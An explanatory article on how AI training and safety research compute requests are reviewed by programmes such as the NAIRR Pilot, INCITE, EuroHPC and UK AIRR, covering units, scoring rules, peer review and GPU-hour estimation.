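# How requests for AI training and safety research compute are evaluated

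## What a compute allocation is and who decides

A compute allocation is a grant of computing time, hardware access or cloud credit for a stated project and period. Physicists and climate scientists have long applied for such grants because a supercomputer costs far more than one research group can afford. Researchers who train or study AI systems now apply too, to the same supercomputing centres, to national AI programmes, or to foundations for money to rent processors. Those inside an AI company ask whoever divides up the company's own machines. When requests exceed what the machines can supply, someone has to compare projects that have little in common and reject some.

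The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot is the main example here because it publishes its procedure in detail. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the pilot, which connects researchers and teachers in the United States with computers, models and data from public bodies and private companies. The pilot provides access but no money, and according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, applicants should already have funding for the research itself.

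### The units

Most AI work runs on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. A GPU-hour is one GPU reserved for one hour, whether or not it does useful work. A node-hour is one server, usually with several GPUs, reserved for one hour.

Confusing node-hours with GPU-hours can multiply the size of a request. In *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, Michael and Middelkoop (2025) show applicants an example of a request that needs fixing. The team asked for 18,000 node-hours on a Texas machine with four Nvidia A100 GPUs in each node, which equals 72,000 GPU-hours. They justified the figure with earlier sets of experiments that took about 1,000 and 2,000 GPU-hours, but included no calculation linking those numbers to the total.

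An hour on some chips is worth more than an hour on others, so some centres charge in service units, which weight each hour by the hardware used. In one example, a class of 150 students needs 20 GPU-hours each for a final project, or 3,000 hours in total. The cloud system the teacher chose charges 32 service units an hour for the type of machine needed, so the request comes to 96,000 units.

Cloud credits are a prepaid balance with a commercial provider, so the amount of computing they buy depends on the provider's prices. API tokens are narrower because they cover only the use of a company's models. An API (application programming interface) lets an outside program send text to a model on the company's servers and receive an answer, and the company charges by the token, a short piece of text. One team that wanted to answer public queries with OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated 50 million tokens in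 and 75 million out each month. At $5 per million tokens in and $15 per million out, the monthly cost is $250 plus $1,125, or $1,375. The team wrote $1,335, a small error, and requested $16,000 for the year. Michael and Middelkoop call this estimate excellent, presumably because a reviewer can follow every step and find the error.

The remaining option is cash, which is the most flexible form because the recipient can rent whatever suits the work. However, the recipient then has to find the processors and bear the risk that prices rise.

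### Training runs and safety experiments

In a training run, a program feeds a model a batch of examples, measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It then repeats these steps with the next batch. A run is the whole sequence, from the starting parameters to the finished model.

When a training run would take years on one GPU, the program splits each step across many GPUs, which must exchange their results before the next step can begin. A large run therefore needs all its GPUs at the same time, connected by a fast network, sometimes for weeks. A thousand GPU-hours spread over a thousand unconnected machines would be almost useless for such a run.

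Researchers also seldom train just once. Another request that Michael and Middelkoop rate as excellent starts from a measured figure of about 500 GPU-hours for one training run on A100s. Four GPUs would finish that run in a little over five days if they worked four times as fast as one. But the team planned 200 runs: 40 for a foundation model (a general model that later work can adapt), 40 to test how well it generalises, 100 to try more efficient designs and 20 to measure scaling. In total, the team requested 50,000 GPU-hours on a machine at Purdue University and 25,000 hours on Intel's Gaudi processors in San Diego.

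Safety research is work to make AI systems reliable, understandable and controllable, or to measure whether they are. Its compute needs vary, but much of it consists of small, separate experiments. For example, a team testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests can send it thousands of prompts in any order, whenever a processor is free, and may need only an allocation of tokens.

Interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model arrives at its outputs, is different because the researcher has to read the model's parameters and intermediate calculations, which tokens don't give access to. A modest number of GPU-hours is enough if the developer has published the parameters of a suitable model. If the question is about a company's unpublished model, the researcher needs the company's cooperation, however much outside compute is available.

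Other safety questions require large runs. To learn whether a training method still makes models safer at large scale, a team has to train a large model with it, and often a second one without it for comparison.

In its first call for proposals, the NAIRR Pilot asked applicants how their hours divided into independent computations and whether the work could be split across several machines. The answers are enough to distinguish many small experiments from one large run, but they don't show whether a project needs access to a model's internals. The current instructions, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), come closer by telling applicants to name the models they require and explain how they plan to get access to them.

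### Who decides

Scientific supercomputing programmes look for research that smaller machines cannot handle. INCITE, which allocates up to 60% of the time on the US Department of Energy's Frontier and Aurora supercomputers, expects most awards for 2027 to fall between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours on each machine. It can draw on test results from the applicant's code and the opinions of an international panel, and later on the project's periodic reports and progress against milestones.

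National and European AI resources put more weight on broad access. In FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*, Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, says she expects the most expensive machines to remain beyond the agency's budget. She wants many researchers to have access "one level down". The European Union's counterpart is a network of AI Factories built around supercomputers suited to AI.

According to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*, compute allocation programmes give companies and scientists free computing time. Recipients submit a short proposal beforehand and a report afterwards.

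Safety funders, mostly foundations and government bodies, want to reduce the risks from AI, and compute is one budget item alongside salaries. They can read the proposal and review the team's past work. But once the team rents processors from a commercial cloud, the team and the cloud provider hold the usage records, and the funder sees them only if it asks.

AI companies want better models to sell and some assurance about what those models will do. Their managers can inspect nearly everything, including code, logs and unpublished results. Outsiders learn how a company divides its compute between training and safety only if the company chooses to publish it.

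### The path of one request

Suppose the team with the 200 training runs applies to the NAIRR Pilot under the steps that Dahan and colleagues set out in January 2026. It can apply at any time. The proposal can be up to three pages long and covers the scientific goal, the estimated resources, the support the team needs, and the team's preparation. Dahan and colleagues stress that this is a request for resources, not a research proposal, and that teams should apply only when they can start immediately.

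To be eligible, a project must have an AI component and finish within 12 months. Everyone using the resources must work through an eligible organisation based in the United States, and the team must make its results openly available. According to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, reviewers will not consider a request sent from a personal email address.

At INCITE, the proposal would now go through two separate examinations. An expert panel carries out the merit review, judging whether the research is worth doing, while the computing centres carry out a technical assessment, judging whether the project can use the machine well. Dahan and colleagues list no separate technical assessment for NAIRR. Its peer reviewers consider six things together:

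- fit with the programme's focus areas
- readiness and the prospect of near-term progress
- feasibility of the technical approach
- need for the resources
- the team's knowledge and experience
- the estimate of resources and its justification

This saves time, but a reviewer who knows the science well may have little idea whether 500 GPU-hours per run is reasonable.

Review takes place about once a month, with a soft deadline on the 15th. Each proposal gets two or more reviewers, depending on its size and complexity. The list of six does not include scientific merit by name, but Dahan and colleagues count failure to demonstrate merit or earlier peer review among the common mistakes. A team that already holds a research grant can therefore point to the expert review it passed to get that grant.

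The focus areas, which matter particularly to safety researchers, have changed. The first call prioritised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", including tests of AI systems and defences against adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail). The nearest entry in the 2026 list is AI methods that enable scientific discovery and improve "interpretability, security and trust". Interpretability projects still fit easily. Researchers studying, for example, whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test would have to argue that their project falls under security or trust, or submit it as one of the other projects that the programme considers secondarily.

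Proposals that pass review go to a matching committee with representatives from every resource provider. The committee can change both the machine and the quantity. For example, it might move the team's 50,000 A100 hours to newer H100 GPUs, where, by the team's own measurements, about half as many hours would be enough. The NAIRR Pilot sets no upper limit on requests. When a good proposal needs more than the chosen machine has free, the programme moves it elsewhere and meets the need as far as supply allows, so a favourable review doesn't guarantee the full amount. Some providers are private companies, so applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask the programme to hide their proposal from the non-government partners.

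Estimates of how long this process takes vary. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility gives the end of the same month for requests that arrive by the 15th, while the NAIRR Pilot tells applicants to expect the end of the following month. Dahan and colleagues allow up to three months, plus one to three weeks to set up access. Their estimate is the most recent and the safest to plan around. Even that is shorter than the wait at INCITE, which closed its call on 15 June 2026 and expects to announce awards in November for use in 2027.

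After the award, the team files progress reports and a final report. In the first round, these were two paragraphs after one month, two more after three months, and three pages at the end.

### From pilot to permanent resource

In September 2026 NSF announced an Operations Center that will run the national portal, coordinate the providers and move suitable parts of the pilot into a long-term resource. NSF counted more than 800 research projects under the pilot. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) gives the center's budget as $35 million over five years and names the San Diego Supercomputer Center as its lead and the Texas Advanced Computing Center as a partner. The budget averages $7 million a year and is for organisation, services and coordination, not for buying processors on a national scale.

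NSF's *Super Intelligence*, a web page that the agency revised after an executive order of 29 September 2026, still lists NAIRR as a pilot. Senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish NAIRR in law, but Congress had not passed it when FedScoop published *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. Neither NSF nor Bruch describes a new way of reviewing requests, so the January 2026 steps remain the best available guide.

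### Five criteria

NAIRR's six considerations deal mainly with whether a project is suitable, needs the machine and can begin. None asks directly how much sooner the result would arrive, or what the same hours would achieve in other hands. A fuller evaluation uses five criteria:

- Merit is the value of the proposed research in the judgement of experts.
- Need is the extent to which the project requires this machine and this many hours, and could not manage with less.
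- Readiness is evidence that the code, data, team and method can use the compute as soon as access begins.
- Expected speed-up is how many times faster the program will run on many processors than on one, and, as a separate quantity, how many times sooner the research result will arrive because of the extra compute.
- Cost-effectiveness is the expected difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it, per unit of money or compute spent.

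## Scientific merit and how reviewers score it

Compute programmes describe scientific merit in similar words. They differ more in what else they count in a project's favour, who scores proposals, and how they convert scores into compute hours.

The table below compares five programmes. Two of them, the American programmes INCITE and the NAIRR Pilot, are described above. EuroHPC's AI for Science access gives researchers time on the European Union's shared supercomputers, and its criteria come from EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025). The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the United Kingdom's pool of public AI supercomputers, and its criteria come from the *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, which the government updated in June 2026. The last is the 2026 AI for Science call from NERSC, the US Department of Energy's computing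 centre at Berkeley Lab.

| Programme | Merit | Strategic fit | Ambition | Responsible research | Also judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE, 2027 call | Importance, originality, soundness of method | No separate criterion | Likelihood of high-impact advances | No separate criterion | Team, milestones, hours, need for a very large machine |
| EuroHPC AI for Science | Excellence | No separate criterion | Innovation and impact | No separate criterion, though the call favours "ethical" AI | Quality of implementation |
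| UK AIRR | Highly credible research outcomes | Alignment with the call's priority areas | Ambition, novelty or an opportunity that requires AIRR | Ethical considerations and how the team will manage them | Earlier use of GPUs, need to scale up |
| NAIRR Pilot | Not listed by name | Fit with the focus areas | Not listed; reviewers look for near-term progress | Not listed | Readiness, feasibility, need, team, estimate of hours |
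| NERSC AI for Science | Scientific significance and innovation | Relevance to the missions of NERSC, Berkeley Lab and the Office of Science | Part of significance and innovation | Not listed | Feasibility, readiness to use the machine at scale, clarity, track record |

Strategic fit can matter more than merit for a safety team. A team that studies whether chatbots deceive their users might do excellent research and still struggle to get time at NERSC, because it would have to connect the work to the missions of a physical-science funder. At AIRR, the team's chances would depend on each call's priority areas.

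AIRR is the only one of the five with a separate criterion for responsible research, which covers how a team handles the ethical problems its own project raises. A medical imaging project with careful plans for patient data could do well on it. Studying AI safety does not in itself earn a project any credit under this criterion.

Ambition and readiness are hard to combine in one proposal, and an untested idea would have trouble at both AIRR and NERSC. AIRR rewards novelty, but it also looks for earlier use of GPUs and evidence that the research can't progress without more of them. NERSC wants teams with proof-of-concept results. Its first awards go up to 10,000 node-hours (40,000 GPU-hours at four GPUs per node), and more is available to projects that show they can use it.

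### INCITE's expert panel

An INCITE proposal includes up to 15 pages on the research. Panels of scientists review its merit, and staff at Argonne and Oak Ridge separately carry out the technical assessment. For the 2026 awards, 109 scientists served on the merit panels. Some proposals also go to a separate panel on data and AI.

INCITE publishes the panel's questionnaire. Panellists first consider the importance of the problem and the chance that a large allocation will lead to a high-impact advance. They compare the proposal's merit and originality with other research in the field and consider its broader impact, which for a company can include business impact. They then assess the method, the milestones, the team and the estimate of hours. If the team requests more than one year, the panellists also decide whether the potential impact justifies it.

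Each panellist ends with one overall rating:

- Excellent means a high-impact question, a very appropriate method and a team made up of the top experts in the field.
- Very Good means the potential for significant impact, though the method may need some modification.
- Good means moderate impact, with a method and milestones that are adequate but not ideal.
- Poor means minimal or incremental impact, an incomplete or inexpert team, and work that would suit another system better.

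These definitions combine several judgements that may conflict. A little-known team with an excellent question fits none of them exactly, so the panellist has to decide whether the question or the reputation counts for more. An important project that needs only a small machine has one feature of a Poor proposal. INCITE publishes no numerical weights, but Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar tell applicants in *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* that success depends mainly on the impact section.

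The ratings then go to an awards committee made up of the centres' directors, their directors of science, the programme manager and senior managers. The committee identifies the top proposals using the panels' ratings, rankings and reports, along with "additional considerations". It uses the technical assessment to check that each of these proposals is ready for the requested machine. Where requests exceed supply, it works out how much time each team needs to achieve something significant, which may be less than the team requested. The Department of Energy must approve every project. A rejected team can appeal over a procedural or clerical error, but INCITE won't reconsider the proposal's relative merit.

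For 2026, INCITE received 142 proposals, counted 88% of them (about 125) as meritorious, and made 75 awards. Roughly 50 proposals that the experts thought worth doing therefore got no time. Demand was high enough that a finding of merit did little more than keep a proposal in the competition. On Frontier alone, teams requested 82 million node-hours and received 37 million. Renewals did far better than new proposals, with 19 of 20 succeeding compared with 56 of 122.

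### EuroHPC's thresholds

EuroHPC JU wanted a faster procedure for AI projects, so it did without a panel. Stylianou, in *Computational Resources for HPC/AI Projects on EuroHPC JU Systems*, sets out the steps for its earlier AI mode, AI and Data-Intensive Applications Access:

1. A team can submit a proposal at any time, and evaluation begins at the next cut-off date, of which there are six a year.
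2. Staff check that the proposal is complete and eligible.
3. Technical reviewers accept or reject it.
4. Two experts score it independently. They hold no consensus meeting, and nobody ranks the proposals.
5. Proposals that reach the thresholds receive a fixed number of node-hours, in order of arrival, until the machine has none left.

The whole process was meant to take one month, whereas review took four months for EuroHPC's regular access and six for its largest projects.

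The experts scored each proposal from 0 to 5 on three criteria: excellence, innovation and impact, and quality and efficiency of implementation. A proposal needed at least 3 on each criterion and at least 10 in total. Scores of 5, 5 and 2 would therefore fail despite adding up to 12, and three scores of 3 would fail because they add up to only 9. EuroHPC JU (2024) also allowed decimals, so 3.4, 3.3 and 3.3 would just pass.

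The minimum of 3 prevents a brilliant idea from making up for a plan that the team probably can't carry out. It also means that a one-point disagreement between experts can decide the outcome. Suppose one expert gives 4, 4 and 3 and the other gives 4, 4 and 2. If EuroHPC JU averages the two, the last criterion comes to 2.5 and the proposal fails, although its total is 10.5. Stylianou does not explain how EuroHPC JU combines differing scores.

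The current AI for Science mode keeps the three criteria, the technical and expert reviews, and the first-come, first-served awards. Access should begin within a month of the cut-off and lasts six months instead of twelve. According to IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPC JU supercomputers* (2025), allocations run from 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours. The call page gives no thresholds and refers applicants to separate documents, so the rule of 3 and 10 is certain only for the earlier mode. It may well still apply, since a European court judgment on lagen.nu quotes the same two numbers from the general rules of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research funding programme.

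### Ranking and partial awards

Awarding time in order of arrival matters most on small machines. At each cut-off in 2024, the MeluXina supercomputer in Luxembourg had 25,000 GPU node-hours to give, and the fixed award was also 25,000, so one project could take everything. If a proposal scoring 4, 3 and 3 arrived on Monday and one scoring 5, 5 and 5 on Tuesday, the weaker proposal would get all the time. The Leonardo supercomputer in Italy had 545,865 node-hours and fixed awards of 50,000, enough for ten projects, so the order of arrival mattered only if more than ten proposals passed.

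If proposals were ranked, Tuesday's would beat Monday's by 15 points to 10. If EuroHPC JU also dropped the minimum score for each criterion, the proposal scoring 5, 5 and 2 would beat the one scoring 4, 3 and 3.

Ranking proposals has two drawbacks, although it seems fairer than making awards in order of arrival. Nobody can receive an award until reviewers have scored every proposal, and tiny differences in score can decide who gets one. A proposal with 13.5 points would beat one with 13.4, though another pair of experts might easily reverse them. Making awards in order of arrival avoids these fine distinctions but favours teams with enough staff to write proposals early, which has nothing to do with merit.

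In its 2025 competition, the Digital Research Alliance of Canada used reviewers' scores both to rank proposals and to decide how much compute each one received. Its scaling function converts a proposal's score into a percentage of the request, so stronger proposals receive a larger share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a score of 4.5 earns 80% and a score of 3.5 earns 40%. Two teams that each requested 100,000 GPU-hours would get 80,000 and 40,000. The Alliance also puts a dollar value on each award, based on what its machines cost to buy and run. This shows the team and its university how large a contribution they have received, but it doesn't measure the value of the research.

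Partial awards support more good projects than a strict cut-off would. They suit a team that can run 400 small experiments instead of 1,000, but a team that needs 100,000 hours to train one model may get little from 40,000. Applicants who expect a cut also have a reason to request more than they need, so reviewers have to check their estimates more closely.

### Applicants as reviewers in the UK

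For some calls, AIRR uses distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals. Anyone who applies agrees to review up to five other proposals within three or four weeks. Staff try to avoid obvious conflicts of interest when assigning proposals. A reviewer who finds another conflict can declare it and will probably receive a different proposal.

Each reviewer gives the proposal one overall rating from one to five stars and should write at least 250 words, commenting on every criterion. Five stars means the proposal meets all the criteria exceptionally well and has no weaknesses. Three stars means it meets most of them acceptably but has weaknesses, and one star means it meets none adequately. The applicants receive the comments unedited.

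AIRR uses only one rating, so unlike EuroHPC it sets no minimum for each criterion. The definitions don't specify how much a serious weakness in one area should lower that rating, so a proposal with outstanding science and a poor account of its ethical risks could reasonably get two stars from one reviewer and three from another.

AIRR automatically rejects a reviewer's own proposal if they miss the deadline for reviews. It also rejects applicants who abuse the system, for example by giving consistently poor or unsubstantiated scores. Reviewers may not use generative AI to prepare their reviews or enter the proposals into any AI model, because the documents are confidential.

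Reviewers are judging their competitors, so they have a reason to score them low. The rule against consistently poor scores should catch someone who gives every rival one star, but it is much less likely to catch someone who gives four stars to proposals that deserve five. That person gains less when more teams apply. If 100 teams apply and each proposal gets five reviews, taking one star off a proposal lowers its average by 0.2, and the dishonest reviewer can affect only five of 99 rivals. If six teams apply and each proposal still gets five reviews, every team reviews all its competitors, and the temptation is much greater.

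Another difficulty is that applicants may have to review proposals outside their own field, so a specialist in protein structure could end up judging an interpretability project. However, every applicant in the pool has recently planned a project for the same machines.

The UK government adopted the method after reviews in 2022 and 2023 encouraged funders to try different ways of assessing applications. It expects the method to reduce the work of recruiting reviewers and organising panels, and sees potential for faster and more consistent feedback, but the guidance includes no results to support this. AIRR's AI for Science route uses nearly the same criteria with different judges. According to *AIRR compute opportunity*, its appointed panellists include AI researchers, other scientists and computing experts. Sending some proposals through both routes would be a good test of whether competitors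 and independent experts reach the same decisions.

### Judging one large training run

Most of these programmes compare many projects of moderate size. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which the European Commission and EuroHPC JU launched in February 2026, had to choose one team to train one very large model. EuroHPC JU (2026) offered the winner up to 2.5% of its total computing capacity for a year. Stylianou (2024) put that capacity at 90 million node-hours a year, which would make the prize about 2.25 million node-hours, or 25 times the largest AI for Science allocation. The real amount is probably higher, because EuroHPC has since added larger machines.

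Entry conditions did much of the selecting. Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026) lists them:

- A company had to lead the team, and industrial participants had to be established in the EU and under EU control.
- Applicants had to have already developed models with more than 100 billion parameters and to have expertise in all the EU's official languages.
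- The new model had to have at least 400 billion parameters and a modular design.
- The team had to comply with the EU's AI Act and publish the model's parameters and architecture.

A team with a better training method could not enter unless it had already trained a model of that size. This precaution is reasonable when one failure would waste the whole prize, but it screens teams by the size of their past models before anyone considers the merit of their ideas.

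The minimum of 400 billion parameters is harder to defend. It measures size, whereas the Commission wants a model that outperforms the best existing systems, so a team could meet the minimum with a large, poorly trained model. The modular design the Commission suggests, called mixture of experts, uses only some of the parameters for each piece of text, so two models with 400 billion parameters can need very different amounts of computing.

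The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) sets out the aims of the competition but no scoring scale or weights. Cineca directs applicants to a separate guide for the rules. Pala's *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model* (2026) reports that on 19 June 2026 the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. According to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*, Domyn's earlier models include two with 263 billion and 355 billion parameters, so it had the required experience. Neither report gives the scores, the losing entries or the reasons for the choice, so outsiders can check that the winner was eligible but not that it was the best entry.

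A partial award would also have been awkward here. With half the hours, the team would have to train on less data or build a smaller model, and a smaller model might fall below the minimum. INCITE's committee can reduce a project to its most important milestones, but for a single training run, releasing the hours in stages and checking the model's progress before each one makes more sense.

### The cost and reliability of review

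The UK's FAIR-Compute report puts the burden of review at 60 to 100 person-hours per round. Berrill and colleagues estimate that an average INCITE award is worth several million dollars, so 100 hours of review is a small expense by comparison. For a round of small allocations, the same work could cost a noticeable share of what the computing is worth. Distributed peer review moves much of the work to the applicants. If we assume a careful review takes two hours, five reviews take each applicant ten hours, and a call with 100 applicants uses 1,000 hours in total.

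There is little direct evidence on whether different reviewers would choose the same compute projects, but INCITE's results for early-career applicants give a hint. Panels rated 95% of these applicants' proposals in the high or middle range of merit in 2023, 61% in 2024 and 93% in 2025. Berrill and colleagues don't explain the drop in 2024, when the applicants may have been weaker or the panels stricter.

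Studies of other kinds of peer review have found that reviewers often disagree. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health and found no agreement in either the scores or the written comments (*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, 2018). But all 25 applications had eventually won funding, and it is harder to agree on how to rank good proposals than to separate them from bad ones. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent 882 papers to two independent committees, which reached different decisions on about 23% of them.

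Neither study involved requests for computing time, where reviewers can check at least some claims against measurements. Still, both suggest that reviewers will be least reliable at the task INCITE most needs them for, which is choosing 75 projects from about 125 that are all worth doing. A programme could reject the weak proposals and hold a lottery among those near the cutoff, but none of the five describes doing this.

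The FAIR-Compute report also records a complaint about "double jeopardy". Researchers who have already passed peer review to win a grant must pass it again to get the computing that the funded work depends on. Suppose a funder accepts 30% of proposals and a compute programme then accepts 46%, INCITE's rate for new proposals in 2026. If winning the grant did not improve a team's chances in the second review, about 14% of teams would get both. A team could have money for researchers' salaries but no computing to run their experiments.

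Separate reviews are defensible because the panel that awarded the grant compared the project with other funding proposals, and may never have considered whether it needed millions of dollars' worth of computing. The method may also have changed since then. And INCITE accepts projects regardless of who funds them, so some applicants have no earlier review for it to rely on.

This defence is much stronger for reviewing need and method a second time than for reviewing merit again. The NAIRR Pilot already lets applicants cite earlier peer review, which seems right for modest requests. INCITE has a better case for judging merit again, because it has to compare projects competing for the same scarce compute hours.

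## The need for the machine and the estimate of hours

INCITE's merit questionnaire has separate items on how well applicants explain their need for such a large machine and whether their estimate of hours is reasonable. An excellent project may not need a supercomputer, and one that does can still request far too many hours. A team that doesn't show it needs the machine should go to a smaller one, while a team with a poor estimate can correct it or accept a smaller award.

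### Whether the work needs this machine

INCITE looks for work that "typically cannot be performed anywhere else". According to INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*, a project usually qualifies if its main runs use about 20% or more of a major part of the machine, such as the processors, memory or network, or if it depends on a hardware feature that only these machines have. On Frontier, which has 9,856 nodes, 20% of the processors means nearly 2,000 nodes running together.

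INCITE may also consider a request too small if its total is less than 20% of an average award. Berrill and colleagues report that the average award on Frontier in 2026 was 827,000 node-hours, which would put the minimum at about 165,000.

INCITE accepts a project made up of many small experiments if a smaller machine would take impossibly long to run them and the team has software to manage them. Bundling small jobs together just to reach the 20% doesn't qualify. Suppose a safety team plans 1,000 interpretability experiments of 40 GPU-hours each. A university cluster with 64 free GPUs could finish them all in 26 days, so the team would probably fail the first condition, however good its research.

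Two UK calls for time on the Isambard-AI supercomputer asked applicants for evidence that a lack of compute was limiting their research. The *AI open access call* (2026) from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public research funder, offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours per project. Applicants had to show that they had used GPUs before and that their progress was "contingent on scaling up access to compute resource". The *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers* required some evidence that "scale of compute, not expertise" held applicants back.

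A team that needs 100,000 GPU-hours and has 10,000 can pass UKRI's test by showing that a shortage of compute is holding it back, but still fail INCITE's, because INCITE would expect it to find the other 90,000 on one of the many mid-sized machines.

The British criterion is hard to apply strictly because nearly every AI researcher can claim that more compute would help. Good evidence of need would be a series of experiments whose results were still changing at the largest model the team had the compute to train. The demand for earlier GPU use is also a problem because it disadvantages teams that have never had access to GPUs, which may be the most constrained.

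The New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT) has a simpler test. Its researchers get a standard allocation of 300,000 service units a year, and NJIT's *Review and Evaluation* requires those who want more to show that their work can't feasibly fit within it. The advisory board also considers the technical plan, the planned results, the fit with NJIT's research strategy and the prospect of outside grants, but not the general merit of the science.

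One objection to all these tests is that they can penalise efficient teams. A team that finds a way to do the same research with a tenth of the compute may drop below INCITE's minimum, while a team with a wasteful method stays above it. INCITE can fairly reply that Frontier exists for work that other machines can't do, and that the efficient team can use another machine. The objection is stronger when a programme also aims to encourage efficiency. Sovereign AI's *Strategic Assets*, a page on the UK government's support for AI companies, includes compute efficiency among its focus areas and a "material compute requirement" among its criteria. A company in that field would have to argue that it needs a lot of compute to develop methods that use less, and it may well need it.

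### Whether the hours follow from the plan

Michael and Middelkoop show NAIRR applicants an example of a weak request, in which a team asks for 18,000 node-hours, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The team's two earlier sets of experiments used about 3,000 GPU-hours together, so the request is enough to repeat both 24 times. The team may have planned 24 repeats, but it never gave a number. It may instead have confused its units and meant 18,000 GPU-hours, which would cover only six repeats, and a reviewer can't tell which reading is right. The team also requested 40 terabytes of storage for datasets that add up to a little over 10, and it didn't explain the other 30.

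Michael and Middelkoop compare the reviewer to someone grading a maths problem. They want the team to explain how the earlier experiments resemble the planned ones, how long each step takes and how many steps there are.

The strong request does this by multiplying a measured 500 GPU-hours per run by 200 training runs. The total is 100,000 GPU-hours on A100s, but the team requested 50,000 GPU-hours plus 25,000 hours on Intel's Gaudi processors. The figures work only if half the runs go to each machine and a Gaudi processor finishes a run in half the time an A100 takes. The team gives timings for A100s and H100s but none for Gaudi. If Gaudi is no faster than an A100, the 25,000 hours would cover 50 runs instead of 100, and a quarter of the planned runs would have no compute.

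The number of runs is also less certain than the hours per run, because a reviewer can check the 500 hours against the team's earlier work but has to take the 100 runs largely on trust. The team plans that many for its efficient designs because it wants a more rigorous search there.

The monthly cost in the request for API tokens should be $1,375, not $1,335. The total for the year is then $16,500, which is $500 more than the $16,000 requested.

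The token counts are a bigger worry. The team's website has about a million users a month, each making several queries, but the request estimates only 50 million input tokens a month, or 50 per user. Even at two queries per user, that is 25 tokens per query, fewer than 20 words. A program that answers questions about data usually has to send the model instructions and relevant records along with the question. Unless only a small share of visitors will use the new tool, the true cost is probably many times higher than the estimate. A reviewer who checked only the multiplication would miss this.

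Michael and Middelkoop's list of common failures has six entries:

- ignoring the required format
- putting references in the main proposal instead of the separate document
- failing to show scientific merit or earlier review
- failing to connect the request to the computational approach
- failing to show feasibility and experience at a similar scale
- writing as if for a research grant

The first two are clerical. The fourth is the fault in the weak request, and the usual remedy is a test run. The NAIRR Pilot's *Generalized Resource Estimation*, a guide for newcomers, describes estimates without any measured speed as the most common cause of revisions. It recommends running the real program on a small part of the data, recording how much it processes per second, and using that rate to estimate the full run.

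In the guide's example, a team adapts a model with 7 billion parameters to 50,000 samples of new data. In a test, one GPU processes about 17 samples a second and two GPUs process 30. At the two-GPU rate, the full dataset takes 0.46 hours, so three runs take 2.8 GPU-hours. Evaluation adds 0.75 GPU-hours, and a 25% allowance for failures and tuning brings the total to about 4.4 GPU-hours.

Even in this example, a reviewer would question the memory figure. By the guide's rule of thumb, training a model of that size takes about 140 gigabytes of memory, yet the test run peaked at 38. Both figures could be right if the team trains only a small part of the model, but the example doesn't mention this.

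### Estimating a training run

A team that plans to train a language model from scratch can estimate the work before it has run anything:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Producing the model's output takes about two of them, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

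For a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The work is 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations.
2. An Nvidia H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision usual for training. At 40% of that peak, it performs about 396 trillion.
3. Dividing the work by this rate gives about 212 million seconds on one GPU, or 59,000 GPU-hours.

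With 512 GPUs, the run would take a little under five days.

The 40% is an assumed model FLOP utilisation, the share of the peak that goes into the model's own calculations. At 30% the run would take about 79,000 GPU-hours, and at 50% about 47,000. Nvidia also advertises a peak about twice as high for models in which half the parameters are zero in a regular pattern. A team that used that figure for an ordinary model would estimate only about half the GPU-hours it needs.

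When a team has measured speeds, they give a better estimate than peak rates. An H100's peak rate is about three times an A100's, but the team behind the strong NAIRR request found it only about twice as fast. The formula is most useful for a first estimate or for checking someone else's.

It also covers only one successful run. The table adds the rest of a plausible project, with invented but realistic quantities.

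| Work | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Final run | 59,000 |
| 20 trial runs with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, about 420 hours each | 8,400 |
| One false start, which the team abandons a fifth of the way through | 11,800 |
| Four hardware failures, each costing 512 GPUs about an hour | 2,000 |
| Tests of 40 saved versions of the model, 50 hours each | 2,000 |
| Total | 83,200 |

The total is 41% above the final run. The NAIRR Pilot suggests adding 20 to 30% early in a project, which would give at most about 77,000 hours, too few for this team. It also suggests two more careful methods. One is to list the extra work item by item, as in the table. The other is to use the team's history. If an earlier project took 1,300 GPU-hours for work that ideally needed 1,000, the team multiplies its new estimate by 1.3.

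The project would fit UKRI's range of 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours but would be too small for INCITE. Even though Frontier's AMD processors are slower than H100s, going by peak rates the whole project would take only about 54,000 node-hours there, a third of INCITE's approximate minimum.

### Where the formula misleads

For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula should use the number of parameters active for each token, not the total. For a model with 400 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and 10 trillion training tokens, the same assumptions as before give about 1.7 million H100-hours using the active parameters and 17 million using the total. The smaller figure is much closer to the hours the run would take. It is probably somewhat low, because the machine still has to hold all 400 billion parameters in memory and move data between the experts, which usually reduces the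 share of its peak speed that it can reach.

Reinforcement learning causes the opposite error. The model generates many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training adjusts the model towards the better ones. Generating a token takes only about 2 operations per parameter, but the model produces each attempt one token at a time, and the processors spend much of that time waiting for data from memory.

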